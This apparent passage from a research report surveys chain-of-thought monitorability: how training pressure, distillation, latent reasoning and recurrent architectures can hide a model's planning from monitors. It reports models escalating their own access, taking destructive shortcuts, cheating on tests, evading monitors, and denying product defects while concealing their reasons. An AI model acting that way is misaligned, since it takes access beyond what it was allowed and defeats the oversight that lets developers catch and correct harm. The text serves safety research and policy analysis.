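If the tests reward cheating and the monitor penalizes every mention of it, the two rewards conflict, because a plan that states the cheating can't score well on both. Requiring the model to reason in capital letters is neutral, because a plan to cheat is just as clear in capitals. Rewarding valid reasoning steps can help, because a model that writes valid steps and uses them is more likely to reach the right answer.

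Experiments in 2026 supported this rule on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they did not. On the coin task, a length penalty alone created a conflict because it pushed the model toward abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with certainty. The models also had more trouble learning from conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier studies found that penalties did no damage.

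To apply the rule, the developer has to know what her tasks reward. A penalty on talk of cheating does no harm if the tasks don't reward cheating. If her tests reward cheating through a flaw she doesn't know about, she will wrongly classify the penalty as harmless, and the chain of thought she needed to find the flaw may stop showing it.

The rule also suggests removing the reward for the task. When Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, the model sometimes escalated its own access or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic responded by adding training environments that penalized this behavior and, according to its risk update, gave no reward for completing the task. In these environments, hidden bad behavior earns no more than good behavior, so training does not favor it.

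### Training with no penalty on the text

If developers reward only correct results, λ is zero, and the chain of thought may even become more revealing. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models on problems whose answers a program could check, with no reward for the content of the reasoning. To measure monitorability, they mostly tested whether a monitor could tell that a hint had affected an answer, and scored the monitor with g-mean², the product of its two success rates. The table gives average changes for the two models on science, code and general questions.

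| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Math | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best score reached in the first 300 steps, so chance probably inflates them a little, but most of the gain clearly came early. The gain also depended on the training data. Training on science questions made one of the models considerably harder to monitor on code questions and on a test of deliberate underperformance. Monitorability did not reliably improve with ability.

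Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt, not to answers depending more on the written reasoning. A model that attends more closely to the prompt may mention a hint more often even if its answer depends no more on its reasoning than before. This is still an improvement for someone who wants to know what influenced an answer, but it is weaker evidence that a written plan will determine what an agent does.

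These results agree with those of Baker and colleagues, whose unpenalized agent became easier to catch as training went on, and with OpenAI's two large training runs, in which monitorability rose early and then leveled off. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a chain of thought can come to hide misbehavior even when training puts no pressure on it.

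### Commitments and accidents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers not train chains of thought to "look nice," or for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. It also declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning, because publication would create pressure to clean it up. Some developers of open models have trained chains of thought for other purposes. DeepSeek, for example, used a harmlessness reward for R1 that scored the chain of thought along with the answer.

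Anthropic's risk update says that the company does not train against monitors that read chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions. First, it trained on transcripts from earlier models, and filters that could read the reasoning had selected some of those transcripts. Second, a technical error let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

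Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. When the company replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, the model performed no worse, so it was probably not hiding information in the wording. The test does not show whether the model had learned to leave things out.

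According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier, separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chains of thought had also been open to oversight during training, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

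Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the 8 percent error. If the checker recognizes the fault, the chance of finding at least one case is

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 0.9998

The same check would have had only about a 1 percent chance of finding an error that affected 0.01 percent of samples. An automatic test could cover far more cases by changing only the chain of thought in a run and seeing whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

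That post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect such errors, ran it on past training, and found that some of its own graders had received chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the runs. OpenAI found no easily measurable difference in the rewards when the grader received the reasoning, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and again saw no effect on the score. It also deliberately graded the reasoning of other models during training, in most cases on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it tested did not change substantially.

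Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that this evidence removes about 80 percent of the concern that the accident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected runs, or 15 in every million runs overall, and the grader had marked down only those, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without any visible change in the average scores. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed concerning statements of some kind at about 3 percent. Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do damage, but overseers would have lost an early sign that the model had a dangerous goal.

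OpenAI's case also shows that an accident is hard to judge from outside. Even a tiny share of a frontier training run may involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments, and OpenAI treats the size of its runs as a trade secret.

Redwood Research suspects that other influences matter more than these accidents. Developers often train new models on text generated by older ones, and a new model can inherit its predecessor's omissions. Anthropic acknowledges such a chain, which goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

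### A strict ban or limited training

The main argument for banning all training pressure on the chain of thought is that developers usually cannot tell when the pressure has become too strong. Baker and colleagues could see the text stop matching the behavior because they had a separate measure of cheating. They think that developers without such a measure may be safer leaving chains of thought unrestricted, even if the resulting models cost more to run or perform slightly worse. A ban is also easier to enforce than a limit, because any effect of the reasoning on the reward is a violation. Finally, reasoning kept out of training can serve as an independent check on whether the rest of the training worked. Anthropic keeps its outer layer of monitors out of training for this purpose.

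One argument for allowing limited training on the chain of thought is that a ban doesn't fully protect it. Transcripts from earlier models and rewards on outputs both still affect the reasoning, so it may deteriorate even if nobody scores it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the benefits of training on reasoning steps might justify some loss of monitorability. A developer could also reward text for being informative, which is different from penalizing it for describing something bad.

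Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested such a reward. They have a model attempt the same prompt several times and compute, for each attempt,

reward = log [ P(output | prompt, its own reasoning) / average P(output | prompt, reasoning) ]

where the average covers the reasoning from all the attempts. (They also divide by the output's length.) Suppose an agent edits the tests in one of four attempts. The probability of that edit is 0.9 after the reasoning that preceded it and 0.1 after each of the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If the probability were 0.9 after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would tell a reader nothing about the edit that the prompt did not. No monitor takes part, so the model gets no feedback on how to deceive one.

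A model could raise this score by giving words private meanings. To discourage this, the method also penalizes changes in what the model outputs after a given chain of thought. The researchers tested the method on a small Qwen model they had first trained to cheat on programming problems and evade a monitor.

| Model | Cheated | Wrote correct code | Cheating caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
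| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After the method without the penalty on changed meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of runs to roughly 17 percent. The gain came mostly from the model producing more of the chains of thought that had already tended to precede correct code, although the reward did not favor correct code as such. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

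In another test, a larger model had learned to deny product defects to customers and to keep its reasons out of its chain of thought. The same kind of training reduced denials from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of the relevant cases and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 39.5 to 93.1 percent. On a set of hard science questions, the training also recovered 56 percent of the monitorability lost to a length penalty, while keeping 80 percent of the token savings. In models without any induced fault, it made monitors better at predicting unsafe replies on all three benchmarks tested.

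Informative reasoning can still leave out what an overseer wants to know. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues proved that a chain of thought can tell a monitor more than the prompt does only if it carries information about the output, but that carrying such information doesn't guarantee it will help. For example, the reasoning might predict every variable name in a program and give no sign that the program cheats.

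In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed more directly at disclosure by training models to describe how hints, extra evidence or pressure in the prompt had affected their answers. One method had the model imitate good examples, another rewarded its reasoning according to a judge's verdict, and a third had a better-informed copy of the model guide it as it wrote. All three generally improved monitorability.

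Fu and colleagues also found that a common score can exaggerate such gains. In the earlier example, where a hint raised the frequency of an answer from 40 to 55 runs in 100, the hint caused at least 15 of the 55. If a monitor flags 20 of the 55, those 20 may include all 15 or none of them. The usual score is calculated for the best case, which gives 100 percent here, while the worst case gives 0. For one model on logic questions, training raised the overall score by 12.45 points under the best-case assumption and lowered it by 6.22 points under the worst.

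The evidence is strong enough to rule out penalizing stated intentions while the task still rewards acting on them. Rewards for informative reasoning look promising, but in most of the recovery tests the researchers had created the fault themselves. Nobody has shown that the improvement lasts through later training, or that it would occur in a stronger agent that had come to hide something on its own. A developer who uses such rewards also needs a measure of behavior that is not used in training. Baker and colleagues had one because they could restore the original tests and rerun the agent's code.

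## How planning moves out of readable text without anyone penalizing it

A developer can leave the chain of thought alone during training and still get a system that writes down less of its planning. Written reasoning is slow and every token costs money, so developers look for ways to get the same decisions with less of it. A plan report copied from the text can therefore lose content even if the developers aren't trying to hide anything.

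### Training a network on a planner's choices

Suppose the owner of the planning robot wants faster decisions. The robot plans 100,000 trips as before, and at every junction the owner records the situation and the turn the planned route required. She then trains an amortized policy on these examples and stops running the search. This is distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower system. The new robot crosses the bridge about as often as the old one. But the training data never included the travel times of 14, 11 and 17 minutes, so there is no particular reason to expect the network to represent them, and a technician no longer has a stored route to inspect.

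AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, used distillation over and over. In each training position it ran about 800 simulations of how the game might continue and counted how often it tried each move. If it tried one move 600 times, another 150 times and a third 50 times, the target π was 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. Training adjusted the network's own move probabilities p to reduce

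loss = −Σ π(a) log p(a)

along with a second term that taught the network to predict the winner. The next search started from the improved network, looked at better moves, and so produced better targets. Eventually the network could propose in a single pass a move that had once taken hundreds of simulations to find.

DeepMind still kept the search for actual games because it made the program much stronger. AlphaGo Zero, the program's immediate predecessor, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played alone. A gap of only 200 points means the stronger player scores about three-quarters of the available points. Developers therefore have a reason to keep planning at run time when they want the best possible decisions, and to drop it when they would accept fairly good ones to save compute.

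The plan can survive distillation. Leela Chess Zero's network, which learned from search in much the same way, represents the later moves of a winning line in its activations. But researchers needed probes and patching to find those moves, while a programmer can just print out a search tree.

The same procedure works on chains of thought. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained small language models to write out every step of a multiplication before the answer. They then deleted the first few tokens of the steps from the training examples, trained the model until it no longer needed them, and deleted a few more, until only the question and the answer remained. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99 percent accuracy. The same model trained only on questions and answers from the start could not get beyond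 four-digit numbers. Xu and colleagues used the same method when they removed written points from star-graph routes, and their mixed results suggest that distillation can remove the text from a task whose steps fit into a single pass, but that a longer task still needs some writing.

Developers could move an agent's planning out of readable text without intending to. A company might log the work of an agent that writes task lists, then train its next model on the situations and actions but leave out the lists to save tokens. If it keeps the lists in the data, the next model will probably learn to write them too. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security in which student models learned more from a teacher's exact reasoning than from summaries of it, which gives developers some reason to keep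 the lists.

### Passing vectors in place of words

A language model ends each pass with a long vector of activations but feeds only one token back in. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that token can carry at most 17 bits of information. In latent reasoning, the model feeds back the vector itself, which can't be read as text. The vector in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold up to 32,768 bits. Much of that capacity probably goes unused, but unlike a word, the vector can represent several possible next steps at once.

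*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with two earlier versions of this idea, Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with vectors during training. CODI uses a teacher that writes out its reasoning, and trains a model that reasons in vectors to match the teacher's internal states. Both distill a written plan into a latent one, and the versions compared take a fixed number of latent steps however hard the problem is.

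Their own design, PLaT (Planning with Latent Thoughts), has two networks. The planner turns the question into a series of vectors, computing each from the question and the vectors before it. The decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. This text never goes back to the planner, so decoding doesn't affect later vectors. The table gives results for versions built on GPT-2 and tested on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems.

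| Method | Right on the first try | Right at least once in 128 tries | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 35.3% | 86.3% | 350 ms |
| Coconut | 32.9% | 66.2% | 101 ms |
| CODI | 40.2% | 69.9% | 240 ms |
| PLaT | 18.4% | 76.1% | 238 ms |

All three latent methods are faster than writing out the reasoning. CODI was also more accurate on the first try, both here and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model it scored 57.2 percent, slightly below the 58.9 percent for written chain of thought. PLaT was less accurate than written reasoning in every comparison on these short problems. These models are far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how latent reasoning would affect a frontier model.

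### Whether the decoded text is true

PLaT appears to offer the speed of a latent plan with a readable plan on request. Whether the readable version is accurate depends on what training rewarded, which was to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(yₖ | sₖ)

where sₖ is the planner's k-th vector and yₖ is the k-th piece of a reference solution. GPT-4 had written the reasoning in these solutions. The loss therefore rewards the two networks for reproducing GPT-4's text. It contains no term that compares the decoded text with what the planner computes or does next.

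As a safeguard, the decoder receives only the current vector, not the question or the text it has already written. If it writes "16 − 7 = 9" for a problem that contains a 16 and a 7, the 16 and the 7 must have come from the vector. But the decoder is itself a full network and may have done the subtraction, so the text doesn't establish that the planner had reached 9 at that point.

Training also doesn't reward the decoder for expressing everything in the vector. Suppose the planner stores a fact in a part of the vector that the decoder ignores, then uses that fact two steps later. Two vectors could then produce identical text but lead to different answers, and the text might be true yet omit the fact that made the difference.

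One latent plan can also be decoded into many different texts. The planner is deterministic, so all 128 tries at a question start from the same point and differ only in the words the decoder chooses. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the first try was right on 36.2 percent of the questions, and at least one of the 128 was right on 80.6 percent. So on about 44 percent of the questions, the planner's output could be decoded as either a wrong solution or a right one. An overseer who decodes the output once sees only one of its possible readings.

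Editing the text, the usual test of written reasoning, can't work here because the planner never reads the text. As with any other latent plan, an overseer would have to change the vectors and check that the decoded text and the later steps change together. She could also try to rebuild the vector from the text, as natural language autoencoders do, to see how much the text leaves out. Without such checks, PLaT's decoded text is a plan report, and nothing in PLaT's training guarantees that it is true. Feeding the text back into the planner would make the planner depend on it, but would also bring back the overhead of writing that the design is meant to avoid.

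### Better prediction and less need to write

Distillation and latent reasoning are deliberate choices. No-CoT capability also rises when a developer simply improves pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave the i-th token of a text before seeing it, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. Their OpenAI study of November 10, 2026 also covers architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover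 (2026) collects further evidence that the correlation is strong and calls on all frontier developers to publish it for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

Planning probably moves out of readable text partly because people leave most of their thinking out of what they write. A mechanic's report, for example, may describe a noise and then name the faulty part without giving the reasoning in between. To predict the part's name correctly, a model has to make the inference within a single forward pass. In this sense, pretraining is distillation from human writers whose text records their conclusions but omits most of their plans. Even developers who choose not to build a latent reasoner can hardly avoid encouraging this unwritten inference, because it makes a model better at predicting text.

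The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. In its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2, 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They measure no-CoT capability by the difficulty of the math problems a model can solve without writing any working, expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the highest figure for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

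Both numbers are estimates. In September, after a short period of testing, AISI had put Astra at about 30 minutes and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. *astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the model's system card, adds that outside researchers can't easily repeat the measurement because OpenAI does not offer the public a setting that switches off Astra's reasoning.

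Solving a math problem that takes a person forty minutes also differs from making a plan that takes a person forty minutes. A competition problem may take a student that long because the key idea is hard to find, and a model that recognizes the idea at once may have few steps left to carry out. A plan for a break-in or a long repair has to allow for results that nobody has seen yet. Still, finding no plan in Astra's text is weaker evidence that none exists than it was for Astra's predecessors, because Astra may be able to form many more plans without writing them down.

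### Control over what the reasoning contains

A model that still needs to write out its reasoning might learn to control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were very bad at this. The researchers paired more than 13,000 problems in science, programming and other subjects with an instruction about the chain of thought (CoT). For example, a model might have to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, or reason only in lowercase letters. CoT controllability is the share of cases in which the model complied.

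None of the 13 models tested scored above 15.4 percent, and the lowest scored 0.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 2.7 percent of its chains of thought but in 61.9 percent of its final outputs. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores by at most 4 percentage points. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both made control worse. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on math.

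OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but acknowledged that nobody knew why it was low or whether it would stay low. By September it had risen sharply. The system card for Astra, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, compares models on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of them, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

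Even Astra's control fades over longer stretches. If a model had the same chance of slipping in every 100 tokens, a success rate of 60.9 percent over 1,000 tokens would mean a 95 percent chance of getting through each 100. Over 10,000 tokens, its chance of never slipping would be

0.609^10 ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 percent. Real slips are not independent, since a model that has worked out how to avoid a word may go on avoiding it. But AISI's tests point the same way. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, and still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only what models do when explicitly told to, and has no figures on how often they shape their reasoning in ordinary use.

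The November study by Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. This is compatible with the March finding because "reinforcement learning" covers very different kinds of training. The open model in the March study, whose controllability fell, trained only on math, which didn't reward following instructions about style. Commercial models also learn to follow detailed instructions in their outputs, and this skill can carry over to their reasoning, much as the effects of output penalties did in the experiments by Drori and colleagues. *astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra's controllability rose during its training.

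Models' growing ability to solve problems without a chain of thought probably contributes too. In the March study, models controlled their written reasoning less well on harder problems and when they needed the reasoning to get the answer. As models come to solve more problems without writing out the steps, they are free to write anything in more of their chains of thought.

Model-generated data is another possible route, because a new model trained on it may inherit the earlier model's control over its reasoning, just as it can inherit the earlier model's omissions. The March researchers also saw an early exception to their trend, in which GPT-5.1 was more controllable than GPT-5. One suggestion was that learning to adjust the length of its reasoning had taught it to control other features too. These explanations fit the known results, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much each one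 matters.

Wang, Low and colleagues call no-CoT capability and CoT controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. But they conclude that the results together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the company had used recurrent depth, which runs the same layers repeatedly for each token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as saying that if the report was true, OpenAI's use of the technique might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in vectors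 instead of words.

The critics objected both to Astra itself and to the precedent it might set. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face. Several researchers told Kahn that Astra's own reasoning might remain readable, but that other companies would now feel free to adopt the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

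OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the use of recurrence. He pointed out that Astra's depth was limited to twice GPT-4's, and said that he expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI later said that Astra was harder to monitor because it was more capable, and that neither the architecture nor direct pressure on the reasoning was responsible.

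The effect of doubling a model's depth depends on how the model uses the extra depth. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, doubling the depth at most doubles the number of steps the model can take without writing them down. If each layer can double the reach of a search, as in the route-finding network that Saparov and colleagues examined, going from four layers to eight raises the reach from 16 steps to 256. Training often fails to find such efficient methods, so the real effect could be small. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, leaves open whether looping layers has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

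*astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability can't be the whole explanation. On the earlier trend, a model as capable as Astra should have been able to solve 5-to-9-minute problems without writing, but AISI's September estimate was 30 minutes. The possible causes listed in the essay include recurrent depth and pretraining data that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor chains of thought. The essay describes a cause introduced by OpenAI as preferable, because OpenAI could then undo it.

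The November study partly supports both sides. Some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so the critics were right to treat architecture as a safety decision. Better pretraining also improves this kind of reasoning, even when the architecture stays the same, so Pachocki was right that avoiding recurrence would not have solved the problem. Because the two effects add up, a developer who expects gains from pretraining has more reason to be careful about architecture.

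The dispute also showed how little the public learns about such decisions. In 2025, a paper by Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. It also asked them to evaluate and report monitorability. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns that request into a filing to the European Commission's AI Office. In Astra's case, the public first learned of the technique from an anonymous source.

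### Who pays for readable reasoning

Less readable reasoning brings easily measured savings on every query. Kahn reports that recurrent depth reduces the computing needed to answer a prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of frontier models. Hashim says the attraction is getting more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. The comparison of latent methods showed that shorter reasoning also reduces waiting time.

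Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Developers use it to find flaws in their training tasks, and customers use it to see why an agent failed. O'Shei argues that users pay for these tokens and need them, because the chain of thought is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong and can let someone stop an agent before it does damage. OpenAI has a more specific reason to keep reasoning readable. Wang, Low and colleagues describe monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are its arguments that its systems are safe enough to train and use. If the chain of thought stops being informative, the company has to find other evidence or be less confident that its systems are safe.

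Much of the value of readable reasoning comes from preventing accidents. Suppose it adds 40 cents to the cost of an agent's job and prevents one serious incident in every million jobs, which works out to $400,000 per incident prevented. That is worth spending if a typical incident does $5 million of damage. But if the developer would bear only 5 percent of the damage, it saves $250,000 for each $400,000 it spends, and dropping the text looks like the better business decision. Liability and reporting rules can change that calculation by moving more of the cost to the developer. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues on grounds of accountability that AI must not be made more capable in ways that prevent people from scrutinizing it.

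A company that gives up a cheaper architecture to keep its model's reasoning legible loses customers to competitors that adopt it. A Frontier Model Forum brief suggests that developers might forgo a change that would slightly increase capability while making the reasoning much less legible. That is the easiest case, and the brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. It offers no recommendation for a change that would make a model much cheaper and its reasoning slightly less legible, which is closer to how OpenAI describes Astra.

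Companies also have a strong commercial motive to hide their models' exact reasoning traces, because rivals can train their own models on them, and a student model learns more from exact traces than from summaries. According to O'Shei, attacks to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now also scans the agent's commands to its tools for leaked reasoning, and if a user edits an earlier message, it discards the stored reasoning that follows that message. These measures don't affect the company's own monitors, but customers still have only summaries to check an agent's stated plan against.
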